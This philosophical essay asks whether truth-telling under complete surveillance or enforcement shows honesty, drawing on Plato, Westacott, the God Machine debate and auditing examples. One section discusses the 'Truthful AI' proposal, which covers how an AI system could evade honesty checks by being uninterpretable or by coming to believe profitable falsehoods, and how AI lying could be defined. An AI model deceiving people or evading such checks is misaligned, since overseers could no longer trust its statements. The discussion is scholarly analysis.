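# Honesty as a Moral Skill and Honesty Enforced by External Constraint

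## What do honesty, disposition and external constraint mean?

Honesty is the virtue of people who tell the truth and do not set out to deceive. The word is also used more broadly. Most people would call a skilled thief dishonest even if he never had to lie, and also an athlete who cheats but is never asked about it. Philosophers ask what these failings have in common, and psychologists measure how often people give in to them. The philosophical literature on lying is large, but the literature on honesty itself is small and mostly recent. Christian Miller, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, claimed in an essay for Templeton Ideas that his field had produced only two articles on honesty in fifty years, not counting his own team's work.

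People often tell the truth under pressure. Witnesses can be prosecuted for perjury, companies have their accounts audited, and people in small towns know that their neighbours gossip. Someone under enough pressure might never say anything false, and it is then unclear whether to call them honest or merely careful. This is partly because "honest" can describe a single statement, a series of statements over some period, or a person, and a speaker can be honest in one of these senses without being honest in the others. The difficulty arises mainly for what *Honesty and the Truth* (Dougherty, 2024) calls communicative honesty, which means telling the truth and not misleading, as opposed to keeping promises or leaving other people's property alone.

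### Honest statements, lies and mistakes

On Miller's account, people act honestly when they do not intentionally distort the facts as they see them. *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency* interprets distorting the facts as representing things to others as being a certain way when one does not take them to be that way. A speaker can do this without consciously planning to.

Miller's best-known example appears in a blog post for Cardiff University, *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* (2021). Samantha, a member of the Flat Earth Society, sincerely believes that the Earth is flat and says so when a friend asks. Her statement is false, but Miller finds no failure of honesty in it because she has told him what she thinks. In a second version, she wants to keep her beliefs secret and tells him that the Earth is round. Her answer is true but dishonest, because she means to mislead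 him about what she believes. Miller also describes James, who grew up in a cult and believes, through no fault of his own, that the world will end in ten days. James is honest if he tells people it will end in ten days but dishonest if he tells them it will end in one, even though both statements are false.

Lying has a narrower definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), by the philosopher James Mahon, gives the traditional one: to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. A fake limp is not a lie, because it is not a statement. Dictionaries often add that the statement must actually be false, but Mahon does not. He cites a Jean-Paul Sartre story in which a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tries to protect a comrade by sending his interrogators to the cemetery,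 believing the comrade is elsewhere. The guards find the comrade there and arrest him. On this definition the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true. Several philosophers have recently denied that a liar must intend to deceive, a dispute that *Lying and Deception* takes up, but a bookkeeper who falsifies a figure to fool an auditor is lying on either view.

An error, by contrast, is a false statement that the speaker believes. Some readers of Miller's post objected that Samantha has to ignore obvious evidence to go on believing in a flat Earth, and that this is a way of lying to herself. Miller partly addresses this objection in *Can We Be Honest* (2026), a later interview with the newsletter Miller's Book Review, by separating how a person came to hold a belief from how she reports it. Someone who ignored the evidence because she did not like it has failed in intellectual honesty,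 and often bears a lot of responsibility for that, but someone who believes the same thing because of a very sheltered upbringing has not. In both cases the report to the friend is honest. This seems right about the report, but one cannot tell from a person's sincere statements, however many, whether she has been honest with herself.

Auditors draw much the same line between error and deceit. A company's managers have to judge whether the business can keep going, and the estimates they use can be biased. The IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards, notes in *Professional Skepticism in Fraud Going Concern Standards* (2025) that such bias can be intentional or unintentional, and counts it as fraudulent when the managers intend to mislead. The same overstatement could therefore be fraudulent in one set of accounts but not in another, depending on the managers' intent.

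Misleading someone with true words is harder to catch. In an essay for Prospect, Miller describes a man named Smith who tells his suspicious wife that he was with Joe last night. He was with Joe for the first part of the night, but he spent the rest with Sarah. Smith has not lied, on the traditional definition, but he left out the second part to deceive his wife, and Miller calls that dishonest. But leaving things out is not always misleading. In the 2026 interview, Miller compares two husbands who say "I was at the bar with the guys" and omit that they went home with another woman. One is talking to his wife, the other to a casual acquaintance at work. Miller counts only the first as dishonest, since the acquaintance has no claim on the information.

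American perjury law does not punish people like Smith. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, accurately, that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, but he did not mention that he had also held a large personal account in Switzerland for more than five years. In 1973 a unanimous Supreme Court held that a literally true but evasive answer is not perjury. According to the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, the jury has to consider whether the witness believed his answer, and the questioning lawyer is responsible for noticing an evasion and pressing for the rest. The ruling concerns what the state may punish. By Miller's test, Bronston's answer was dishonest if he meant to mislead, even though it was true.

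### Must an honest person be right?

Miller ties honesty to the facts as the speaker sees them, but Dougherty argues that honesty also aims at the truth itself, as belief does. To believe something is to take it to be true, so a false belief falls short as a belief even if the person holding it did nothing wrong. He thinks aiming at the truth is likewise part of what makes an act honest, because nobody makes an honest statement without intending to express the truth. An honest statement that is true is therefore a better instance of honesty than one that is false. Dougherty concludes that an ideally honest person reliably says what is true, and so must have found out what is true.

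A defender of Miller could reply that honest speakers aim only to express their beliefs. Dougherty doubts that speakers ever aim to express a belief without also aiming to state a truth. For example, a man who says he believes his friend Frida is innocent is trying to state a truth about his own mind. Dougherty also argues that people care about honesty mostly because they want to learn about the world from each other. They also want to learn what others think, but that usually matters less.

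Dougherty does not call Samantha dishonest. In his view, her sincere false report passes the threshold for honesty but misses the ideal, and she may have been completely honest in the sense of being as honest as she could be. His disagreement with Miller is therefore smaller than it looks, and may partly be about which virtue to blame. Miller attributes Samantha's mistake to failures of open-mindedness, curiosity or wisdom, while Dougherty attributes part of it to a shortfall in honesty. The comparison with belief makes a fair case about statements, but it applies less clearly to character. A kind act aims at helping someone, yet a well-chosen present that happens to do harm does not clearly make the giver less kind.

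### Records and persons

A truthful record is the share of a speaker's statements over some period that were true. A scorer can check each statement against the world, as fact-checkers do, or against what the speaker believed at the time. A person like Samantha may score very differently under the two methods.

At various points in Donald Trump's first presidency, about three quarters of Republicans told pollsters that he was honest, while the Washington Post's fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading statements. In *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) explain this mismatch by distinguishing two conceptions of honesty. Belief-speaking is saying what one thinks and feels without regard to accuracy, while truth-seeking is looking for accurate information and changing one's mind in response to it. The researchers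 measured how closely about 4.5 million tweets by members of Congress, from 2011 to 2022, resembled two lists of 37 keywords, one for each conception. Both kinds of language became more common in both parties. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking was associated with links to news sources that scored 12.8 points lower on a 100-point scale of trustworthiness. The researchers found no such association among Democrats. Because politicians can use the language of sincere conviction without being sincere, the tweets don't show whether they said what they believed.

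Bronston's answer would still get past both methods, because a fact-checker would find it true and someone who could read his mind sentence by sentence would see that he believed it.

Calling a person honest goes beyond any record, since it attributes a disposition: a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The usual example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that tends to shatter when something strikes it. The glass may sit in a cupboard for fifty years and never break, and it is fragile the whole time. People have dispositions as well. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, puts the fragile thing next to the irascible man, who would become angry if someone provoked him, and who may be having a quiet week. (How to turn these "would" statements into a proper definition is a disputed matter.)

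Honesty in a person is a more complicated disposition than fragility in a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deep disposition that shows itself in many ways. The honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something, but she also prefers honest friends, dislikes seeing deception succeed, and tries to bring up her children to be honest. It is therefore reckless to credit someone with the virtue after one good action, or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing why the person did them. The disposition also has to be robust, meaning that it holds across a range of possible circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers. Few people would call her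 honest. Miller and others also require a good motive, though this condition is contested.

### External constraints

An external constraint is anything outside a person's own values that makes lying disadvantageous or impossible. Constraints work in at least three ways that are worth distinguishing.

Detection with punishment is the most familiar external constraint. An inspector checks what someone has said and penalises any lie that turns up. Miller's example in Templeton Ideas is the computer surveillance business that grew up when universities moved to take-home exams during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose a lie would bring a gain *g*, the chance of detection is *p*, and the penalty if detected is *F*. Someone who cares only about his own payoff, and who keeps the gain even if caught, will lie when *g* is greater than *p* × *F*. With a gain of 500, a penalty of 2,000 and a one-in-ten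 chance of detection, the expected penalty is 200, so he will lie. If the inspector checks everything, *p* rises to 1 and the expected penalty rises to 2,000, so he will not.

Reputation constrains people in a similar way, but without an inspector. Many people each see a little of what someone does and tell others, and the penalty is their bad opinion. Ellen, another of Miller's characters in the Prospect essay, never steals from her office, cheats on her taxes or tells a serious lie, because she is obsessed with making a good impression and fears that her peers would condemn her. This kind of constraint works only where other people might notice, and Ellen may still tell a few white lies. Miller says it would be no better if she were honest only to avoid feeling guilty. That may be so, but guilt is not an external constraint in the sense used here, because it depends on standards she already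 holds and she can feel it when no one is watching.

A device that makes lying impossible leaves a person nothing to weigh up. Such complete constraint is found only in fiction, as in the film *The Invention of Lying*, mentioned in Live Science's *The Truth About Lying*, which imagines a world where no one can lie. Real devices prevent only some dishonesty. For example, Miller thinks that universities can now do little about plagiarism in take-home papers except stop setting them and move all graded work into the classroom. This removes the opportunity to plagiarize, whereas a harsher penalty would only make the consequences worse. Similarly, a glass wrapped in enough packing will survive a blow, though on the usual view it is as fragile as before.

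Truth-telling is compliance when it depends on an external constraint and would stop without it. A person can be under a constraint without her truth-telling depending on it. She has internalised a standard of truthfulness when she holds it as her own and follows it whether or not anyone is watching.

In a hypothetical firm, two bookkeepers, Ada and Ben, work under a complete audit. An auditor checks every figure they submit against the bank statements and receipts, misses nothing, and reports any falsification to the firm, which dismisses whoever did it. Each files 100 reports. Some of these are occasions of temptation, because a false figure would have earned the writer a bonus if nobody had checked. All 200 reports are accurate, Ada and Ben believe every figure in them, and neither has arranged the figures to mislead. Both therefore have a perfect truthful record however it is scored,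 so the disagreement between Miller and Dougherty doesn't affect either case.

Ada would have filed the same 100 reports with no audit at all, while Ben would have falsified figures when he stood to gain. But the auditor was there every time, so nothing either of them wrote shows the difference. Is Ada honest and Ben not, if they differ only in what they would have done in circumstances that never arose?

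## What does the case of the constantly watched speaker show?

The audit that covers Ada and Ben is a small version of the watched-speaker case, a thought experiment about someone who lives under complete surveillance and never tells a lie. Philosophers have published several relatives of the case, most of them about wrongdoing in general. Set out as an argument about honesty, it has five steps:

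1. A speaker knows that an inspector checks everything she says, detects every lie, and imposes a penalty greater than anything she could gain by lying.
2. She tells no lies over some long period, so her truthful record, scored against what she believed, is perfect.
3. A speaker who cared only about her own payoff would have had the same record under the same inspector.
4. An honest person would go on telling the truth if the inspector left, at least on ordinary occasions of temptation.
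5. So the speaker's record does not show that she is honest.

The argument limits only what an observer can learn from the record. Neither the fifth step nor anything else in the case supports the claim that the speaker is not honest. Ada fits the speaker's description, and she would have filed the same reports with no audit. The argument also holds only if the surveillance is complete. Under a weaker audit, a self-interested bookkeeper would sometimes lie, so an accurate report is some evidence about the person who wrote it.

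We need to know what role the inspector plays in the speaker's truth-telling to judge whether she is honest. Similar published cases are useful because this role differs from case to case.

### Plato's ring

The oldest related thought experiment removes the watcher. In Book II of Plato's *Republic* (359–360), the character Glaucon, Plato's brother, tells a story about a shepherd who served the king of Lydia and was an ancestor of a man called Gyges. After an earthquake opens a chasm where his flock is grazing, the shepherd climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He later discovers that turning the ring's setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He arranges to join the messengers going to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

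Glaucon then supposes that a just man and an unjust man each have such a ring. He says nobody would be strong enough to stay just, and both men would take what they liked from the market and kill whomever they pleased. He infers that people are just only under compulsion, because everyone believes that injustice benefits him more when he can get away with it. Glaucon is reviving this view so that Socrates will refute it, and does not endorse it himself. Applied to honesty, the view is that all truth-telling against one's own interest is compliance, and that nobody is like Ada.

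That is a prediction about how people behave, and a story about one shepherd is poor evidence for it. The ring also both removes the chance of detection and brings much larger gains within reach than a bookkeeper has, since an invisible man can walk into a palace. Someone might give in to the offer of a kingdom and still file accurate expense claims when nobody checks them.

A less famous passage just afterwards (360e–361d) is closer to the case of the watched speaker. When Glaucon compares the just life with the unjust one, he insists that the just man must have a reputation for injustice. If people honoured the man for his justice, Glaucon says, it would be unclear whether he was just for the sake of justice or for the honours. This is the reasoning of step 3, with rewards in place of penalties. Glaucon proposes to remove every outside reason for being just, let the man suffer for his bad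 reputation, and see whether he changes. This test is harder than sending the inspector away, and an honest person might fail it.

### A camera in Eden

Emrys Westacott, in *Does Surveillance Make Us Morally Better?* (2010), reverses Plato's thought experiment by adding a watcher instead of removing one. He imagines that God has pointed a closed-circuit camera at the tree of knowledge in the garden of Eden. Eve reaches for the fruit, notices the camera and changes her mind, so she and Adam stay in paradise. The camera does not take away her free will, because she still makes a choice. Westacott suggests that God would nevertheless object, since he wants people to make the right choice for the right reason and Eve has acted out of self-interest. If the camera had lost power, she would have taken the fruit. Westacott compares this God to Immanuel Kant, who gave no moral credit to a shopkeeper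 whose reason for charging fair prices was that they were good for business.

In the story, Eve was already reaching for the fruit, so the reader knows what the camera prevented. The watched-speaker case leaves out this information. If Eve had walked past the tree every day with no interest in the fruit, the camera would still have recorded that she never ate it, but Westacott's God would have had no reason to complain.

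Westacott also tells a history of traffic enforcement in six stages. At first there are no rules. Then the government sets speed limits, which drivers ignore because nobody enforces them. Police patrols deter a few drivers, and more patrols with radar make speeding imprudent. In the fifth stage, cameras and satellites automate detection and prosecution, and speeding becomes stupid. In the last stage, a computer in every car reads the local limit and prevents the car from exceeding it, so drivers can speed only by tampering with the mechanism.

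A driver who keeps to the limit under speed cameras could still speed, so she has at least decided not to, even if only to avoid a fine. Once a computer in the car controls her speed, she no longer has that option, and her driving is not even evidence that she is prudent.

One could welcome this history on moral grounds. As surveillance improves, doing right and doing well for oneself come closer together, and people form law-abiding habits. Westacott sets against this a Kantian worry that people who rarely have to choose between duty and advantage get no practice at it, and that their moral selves wither. He considers four replies to the worry:

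- Everyday life will still supply plenty of hard choices, for instance about how to treat family and friends.
- Nobody should want to preserve moral struggle for its own sake, any more than one should regret a long peace because it offers few chances for heroism in battle.
- What people do matters, and what they desire does not.
- Kantians should welcome surveillance, because the habits it instils eventually become people's own, until most wrongdoing is inconceivable to them.

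If only conduct matters, the difference between Ada and Ben is unimportant, but it still exists. The suggestion that surveillance instils good habits is more interesting, because it implies that Ben might become like Ada if the audit went on long enough. Whether surveillance does this is an empirical question that the garden and motorway examples can't answer.

Westacott grants that these replies have force, but he doubts that they fully answer the worry, and he describes two colleges to show why. Scrutiny College has cameras in every examination room, phone jammers and its own plagiarism-detection software, and it expels anyone for a first offence. It boasts in its guide that students cheat less there than on any other campus in the country. Students at Probity College sign an integrity pledge each year, and their professors set take-home exams, leave examination rooms unsupervised and don't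 use detection software. Westacott expects most people to prefer Probity, for themselves and for their children. He takes this as a sign that they still care about the Kantian ideal of doing right because it is right.

The preference for Probity may have little to do with that ideal. Surveillance invades people's privacy and suggests that someone distrusts them. Westacott himself says that it corrodes relationships for this reason, so a student might choose Probity simply because she does not want the college to treat her as a suspect. Other applicants might well prefer Scrutiny, since employers value a degree less if they suspect that graduates cheated to get it.

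To separate these motives, suppose that Scrutiny hides its cameras, uses them only to record, and lets its students believe they are on their honour. The students would then get the same practice in resisting temptation as students at Probity, although the college would still be spying on them. Anyone who still preferred Probity would need a reason other than moral growth. Whichever college people prefer, they can't infer anything about a particular student from the comparison. Someone who would never cheat could spend four years at Scrutiny and leave as honest as she arrived.

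### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

Even under complete surveillance, a speaker can lie and accept the penalty. Other thought experiments remove that ability. They come from a dispute in bioethics over whether to improve people's morals with drugs or other biomedical means, as the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed.

John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objected that such methods might take away people's "freedom to fall". The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man able to stand but free to fall. For Harris, people's freedom lies in being able to know what is good and still fail to do it. If something ensured that they always did what they knew was good, doing good would no longer be a choice, and Harris writes that "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

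Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, replied with an extreme case, an imaginary computer called the God Machine. It monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to murder, rape or torture, the machine makes him change his mind or forget about it. It leaves everyone else alone. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the machine, arguing that it would leave people extensively free and would spare the victims of terrible crimes.

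The God Machine does not block ordinary lies. Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. They say that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as tax evasion, which usually involves lying to the authorities. A machine that blocks every lie is therefore an adaptation of their case, and their argument gives no reason to build one. But imagining one helps us ask whether a person could be honest when she is unable to lie.

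In *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, Diéguez and Véliz base part of their answer to Harris on an example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. In their version, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot and secretly arranges to manipulate Jones into doing it if Jones hesitates. Jones does not hesitate, so Black never acts. Because of Black's arrangements, Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully responsible for it.

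Persson and Savulescu turn this into an example about doing right. A "freaky mechanism" in someone's brain would irresistibly change her decision if she were about to choose wrongly, but she chooses rightly for her own reasons and the mechanism never activates. They see no reason to deny her credit. In their view, praise depends on what actually led to her decision, and the mechanism had no part in that.

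Suppose that Ada and Ben each have a standby device of this kind, set to block false reports, and that neither knows about it. Both again file 100 accurate reports. Ada's device never acts, and her reports are as much her own as they would have been without it. Ben's device acts every time he is about to falsify a figure. A log of the devices' interventions would therefore show a difference between them, but the auditor's log would not, because he never caught either of them doing anything wrong.

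Someone might object that Ada's device does matter, because she has lost something even if she never notices. Harris (2016) makes a similar argument in *Moral Blindness*. If officials secretly cancel a man's passport, he is no longer free to travel, even if he never tries to. If the God Machine erased Harris's Italian while he slept, he would have lost an ability, even if he died before he next had a chance to speak it. Harris also cites John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room because he likes the company, unaware that someone has locked the door. Locke said that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that he stays freely, because the lock does not affect his deliberation.

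Both sides may have a point, since Harris is concerned with the options the man still has, while Persson and Savulescu are concerned with how he decides. Honesty seems to depend on how a person decides. The man still wishes to stay even though the lock prevents him from leaving, and Ada is still unwilling to falsify reports even though her device makes it impossible. Harris's example of forgotten Italian even supports the view of honesty as a disposition, because it depends on the idea that a person can have or lose a capacity without her behaviour showing it.

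Robert Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013) makes a political objection to the God Machine. Sparrow borrows Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master could interfere in any part of the slave's life but chooses not to. The slave is still unfree, and Sparrow thinks the God Machine would dominate people in the same way even if it never intervened. This is a strong reason not to put anyone under such a machine, but it gives no reason to doubt the honesty of the people under it, since a slave can be honest.

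Knowing about the device makes a bigger difference. Jones does not know about Black, but people would know about the God Machine. In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young (2020) argues that they therefore could not properly praise themselves or each other for abstaining from the crimes it prevents. He says abstaining ordinarily deserves praise because the person knows she could have done otherwise. This seems plausible for single acts. If everyone knew that a device made lying impossible, it would be strange to praise someone for a true statement. But the speaker might still have had no wish to lie, in which case she would remain truthful if the device broke down. An audit leaves Ada more room for credit than the device does, because she knows that she could falsify a figure and accept dismissal.

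The "must" in Harris's remark about doing what you must can also refer to either an external constraint or a person's own character. People sometimes say "I couldn't lie to her" to describe their character, when no device is stopping them. Diéguez and Véliz point out that a well brought-up person may never treat serious wrongdoing as an option, and they deny that this makes her less free than an evildoer. They read Aristotle as saying that the truly virtuous have no temptations. If this is right, "must" rules out virtue only when the necessity comes from outside the person.

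Persson and Savulescu do not count the freaky mechanism as a moral enhancement, because it does nothing for a person's motivation to do right. Harris, on the other side of the debate, does not count the God Machine as one either. Sparrow makes the same point with sedative gas, which can stop an assault without improving the attacker. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson still argue that the machine would be worth having, because the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. They could be right, but the machine would benefit the victims without making the would-be murderers any better.

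### Six kinds of monitor

A monitor can influence a speaker without ever acting. In Frankfurt's example, Black has no influence on Jones because Jones has never heard of his plan. Ben, however, knows about the auditor, and this keeps every one of his reports accurate even though the auditor has never had to report him. A monitor is idle, in the sense that matters here, when it makes no difference to what the speaker decides. Counting how many people it has caught cannot establish this, because a monitor that deterred every false report would also have caught nobody.

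The variants below differ in whether the monitor exists, whether the speaker knows about it, and whether it punishes lies or prevents them.

| Variant | What explains the truth-telling | What would follow removal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive monitor: she knows about it, and the penalty settles what she says | Fear of the penalty | She would lie when she stood to gain |
| Known but idle monitor: she knows about it, but it makes no difference to what she decides | Her own standards | She would go on telling the truth |
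| Hidden monitor: it checks her statements without her knowledge | Whatever guides her when she thinks nobody is checking | No change |
| Blocking device: it makes lying impossible | The device, on any occasion when she wanted to lie | She would lie if she had been wanting to, and otherwise carry on |
| Standby device: it would secretly prevent a lie, but she never starts to tell one | Her own decisions | No change on occasions like those she has already met |
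| Imagined monitor: she fears it, but it does not exist | Her belief that someone is checking | There is nothing to remove, but she would lie once she stopped believing in it |

A hidden monitor is the most informative of these for an observer, because it checks what the speaker says without giving her a reason to be truthful. Passing its checks still does not prove that she is honest, because she may be afraid of some other inspector, or of what her friends would think if they found out she had lied.

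The definition of compliance as truth-telling that depends on an external constraint should be widened to cover truth-telling that depends on the belief that such a constraint exists. Suppose that a shop assistant reports his takings accurately only because he is afraid of a camera that is really an empty plastic case. The case does not make lying any riskier, so strictly speaking he is under no external constraint, but he is no more honest than Ben. For the same reason, the firm could find out what Ben would do without the auditor only if it dismissed the auditor and told Ben. If it kept the dismissal secret, Ben would go on filing accurate reports.

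Religious belief is a familiar example. Westacott describes surveillance technology as a replacement for the idea of an all-seeing God who rewards and punishes. A woman who tells the truth only because she expects God to punish liars has a decisive monitor if God exists and an imagined one if he does not. It would be very odd if her honesty depended on whether God exists.

### Does depending on a watcher exclude honesty?

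These cases suggest that a speaker can be honest while being watched, unless their truthfulness depends on being watched. The first part seems secure, since Ada is honest under a complete audit and the mere presence of a hidden camera cannot make a person dishonest.

The claim about dependence is true of people but not of single statements. On Miller's account, every report Ben filed was honest, even though he would have falsified others. But Ben lacks the disposition to be honest, however many honest statements he makes.

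Dependence also comes in degrees. A third bookkeeper, Dora, would report accurately without an audit unless a false figure would earn her more than 10,000. Only one of her 100 reports gives her that opportunity. She tells the truth in that report because of the audit, but would tell the truth in the other 99 without it. Calling her dishonest would be harsh, and most people who resist ordinary temptations probably have a similar price. It is more accurate to say that she is honest up to that amount and that her truth-telling above it is compliance.

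The hardest case for the claim is a person who arranges her own surveillance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. One of the drivers in Westacott's history buys a car with cruise control, which lets her keep to the speed limit without effort. Sparrow accepts that people who use drugs to restrain themselves in this way may become more autonomous. Suppose that a fourth bookkeeper, Eric, knows that he gives in to temptation and asks the firm to audit everything he writes. Without the audit he would falsify figures, as Ben would.

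Eric's truth-telling depends on the auditor, so on a strict reading he is merely compliant, but the auditor is there because Eric cares about telling the truth. If the firm cancelled the audit, Ben would be pleased, while Eric would ask for it back. Eric falls short of Aristotle's virtuous person, who feels no temptation, and calling him fully honest would be an exaggeration. Still, unlike Ben, he holds the standard as his own, even though he cannot keep to it unaided. Dependence on a watcher therefore seems to count against a person's honesty without always ruling it out, and how much it counts depends partly on why the watcher is there.

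An opponent could avoid these complications by rejecting step 4 and denying that honesty depends on what a person would say in other circumstances. The firm wanted accurate accounts and received 200 accurate reports from Ada and Ben, so on this view it has every reason to call them both honest.

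## Is honesty a high rate of true statements, or what someone would say unwatched?

A respectable theory of character, which we can call the rate view, supports calling Ada and Ben equally honest. It holds that an honest person is just someone who told the truth at a high rate over some period.

### The case for counting

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire defended the general idea in a 1953 paper, *Dispositions*. He thought words for character summarise how a person has tended to behave so far, which makes character traits unlike properties such as solubility. A sugar lump that never touches water is still soluble, but a man who has never done anything generous is not generous, and anyone who calls a man generous should be able to give examples. Richard Brandt rejected this summary theory in a 1970 paper on traits of character. He thought traits were closer to lasting wants and aversions,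 which a person can have before she acts on them.

In 1983, the psychologists David Buss and Kenneth Craik turned the idea into a method called the act-frequency approach. On this approach, calling Mary arrogant means that over some period she has performed many arrogant acts compared with other people. Researchers ask one group to list acts that are typical of a trait, ask another group to rate how typical each act is, and then count how often a given person performs them. Because a trait in this sense only summarizes what Mary has done, it does not explain why she did it.

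The rate view of honesty has obvious attractions. A man who has lied to his customers for ten years can always say that he would have been honest in a better job, but he gets no credit for that on the rate view. The view also relies on records, which can be inspected. The firm can compare 200 reports with its bank statements, but it can't check the reports that Ben would have written in an unaudited year.

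However, Hampshire's contrast is not enough to support the rate view. He may be right that nobody is honest without having done some honest things, and Ada and Ben have both done plenty. But it does not follow that being honest is only a matter of having done them.

### A truthfulness standard for machines

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, make the practical argument about AI systems that produce statements in ordinary language. They ask what standard society should hold these systems to, and they recommend truthfulness in preference to honesty. They define both, along with a third property:

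- A system is truthful if everything it states is true.
- A system is honest if it believes everything it states.
- A system is undeluded if everything it believes is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful. A system that never states anything is trivially honest and truthful, so developers should also want systems to state truths when asked. No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard forbids only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant.

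Evans and colleagues argue that an honesty standard is hard to apply to AI because it depends on what a system believes. It was unclear what a language model like GPT-3 believed, if it believed anything, and a developer could evade an honesty check by building a system that nobody could interpret. A company's spokesperson may also sincerely tell the public something that other staff know to be false. One might say that the company lied, and a network of AI systems could produce falsehoods in a similar way. An honesty rule that forbids only statements the system disbelieves could also encourage delusion, because the system could comply by coming to believe a profitable falsehood, much as a car dealer might talk himself into thinking that a car is sound before he sells it.

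These are good reasons for a regulator to count falsehoods, but they do not show that honesty consists in a low count, and Evans and colleagues do not claim that it does. They use "honest" for a match between statement and belief, and they think certifying honesty could be a useful part of a wider standard.

The philosopher N. G. Laskowski thinks that conversational AI systems should be honest and not merely truthful. MINT's *Book Chapter*, a notice from a research group he is affiliated with, describes his chapter as a detailed rebuttal of the objections in *Truthful AI* and a theory that AI honesty is a matter of vindicating people's expectations. His work on human honesty with Nathan Robert Howard suggests why expectations might matter. They hold that acting honestly is "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow", according to the University of Maryland's *Nick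 in Political Philosophy* (2026). Stairs (2024), in *Nicholas Laskowski*, calls their account the constitutive norm and trust model. A constitutive norm is a rule that helps make an activity what it is, as the rules of chess do. On an account like this, an athlete who cheats is dishonest even if he is never asked about it and tells no lies.

Smith truthfully told his wife that he was with Joe but left out Sarah, so his statement would satisfy a rule against falsehoods. Evans and colleagues would deal with a machine like Smith by asking it whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. A truthful system would have to admit this or stay silent, but only if someone thought to ask. If honesty means living up to what the listener was entitled to expect, Smith's answer is dishonest whether or not his wife follows it up. Laskowski therefore seems closer to the truth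 about honesty. That does not make an honesty standard easier to enforce, because an assessor would have to decide what the listener was entitled to expect, which is usually harder than checking whether a sentence is true. A society could sensibly start with a rule against falsehoods for that reason.

### Three salespeople with the same record

The rate view has a problem as an account of what honesty is, because two people can be truthful equally often but differ in how often they lie when tempted. Suppose Fay and Gus sell cars. Each made 1,000 statements to customers last year and told 10 lies, so each said what they believed 99% of the time. Both lie only when they have something to gain. Fay was tempted only 10 times all year and lied every time, while Gus was tempted 200 times and lied in 5% of those cases.

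Let *N* be the number of statements a speaker makes, *T* the number of temptations she meets, and *q* the share of temptations in which she lies. Her rate of truthful statements is then 1 − *qT*/*N*. This is 1 − (1 × 10)/1,000 for Fay and 1 − (0.05 × 200)/1,000 for Gus, so both have a rate of 0.99. *q* depends partly on the speaker's character, but *T* depends mostly on the job. If Fay and Gus swapped jobs and kept their habits, Fay would tell 200 lies a year and her rate would fall to 80%. Gus would tell about one lie every two years, and his rate would rise to 99.95%.

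A defender of the rate view can reply that we should count only the cases where a speaker was tempted to lie. Fay then scores 0% and Gus 95%, which is a real improvement because it is much closer to what most people would say about them. But counting loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive, because the scorer now has to know what each speaker stood to gain. It also treats every temptation alike, so a lie for 5 counts the same as a lie for 50,000.

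David Hume described a character who is a counterexample to the improved version too. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a "sensible knave" who accepts that honesty is generally the best policy and follows that rule, but takes advantage of all the exceptions. The knave acts dishonestly when it would add a good deal to his fortune without doing much damage to social cooperation. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to satisfy anyone convinced by this reasoning. He thought that honest people are too averse to treachery for profit to outweigh it. He also thought that knaves tend to overreach and get caught, which would make their records worse than they plan, but a careful enough knave could avoid this.

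Suppose that a third salesperson, Hal, is such a knave. He is tempted to lie 200 times, but in 190 of those cases the customer could easily find out the truth, so he lies only in the other 10. Gus also lies 10 times, but he lies on bad days, whether or not it is safe, and only one of his lies comes when nobody could have caught him.

| | Fay | Gus | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
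| Temptations | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Temptations where a lie was safe | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Lies | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Truthful record | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Truthful when tempted | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Truthful when tempted and safe | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Gus and Hal differ only in the last row. If customers could no longer check anything, Gus would presumably still tell about 10 lies a year, while Hal would tell 200.

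The defender could adopt the last row as the measure of honesty, but that would give up most of the rate view, which was meant to cover everything a person says, not only what she says when she is tempted and unwatched. Under a complete audit there are no such occasions, so Ada and Ben both score zero out of zero, even though Ben is a sensible knave who would exploit an exception if his auditor left him one.

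Even Evans and colleagues use hypothetical situations to define precisely what counts as a lie by an AI system. They consider many nearby situations in which the facts were different or the speaker had been exposed to different information. They count a falsehood as a lie if, across these situations, what the speaker said would have closely followed what benefited it and hardly followed the facts. Hal's falsehoods fit this definition well.

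### What would happen if the watcher left?

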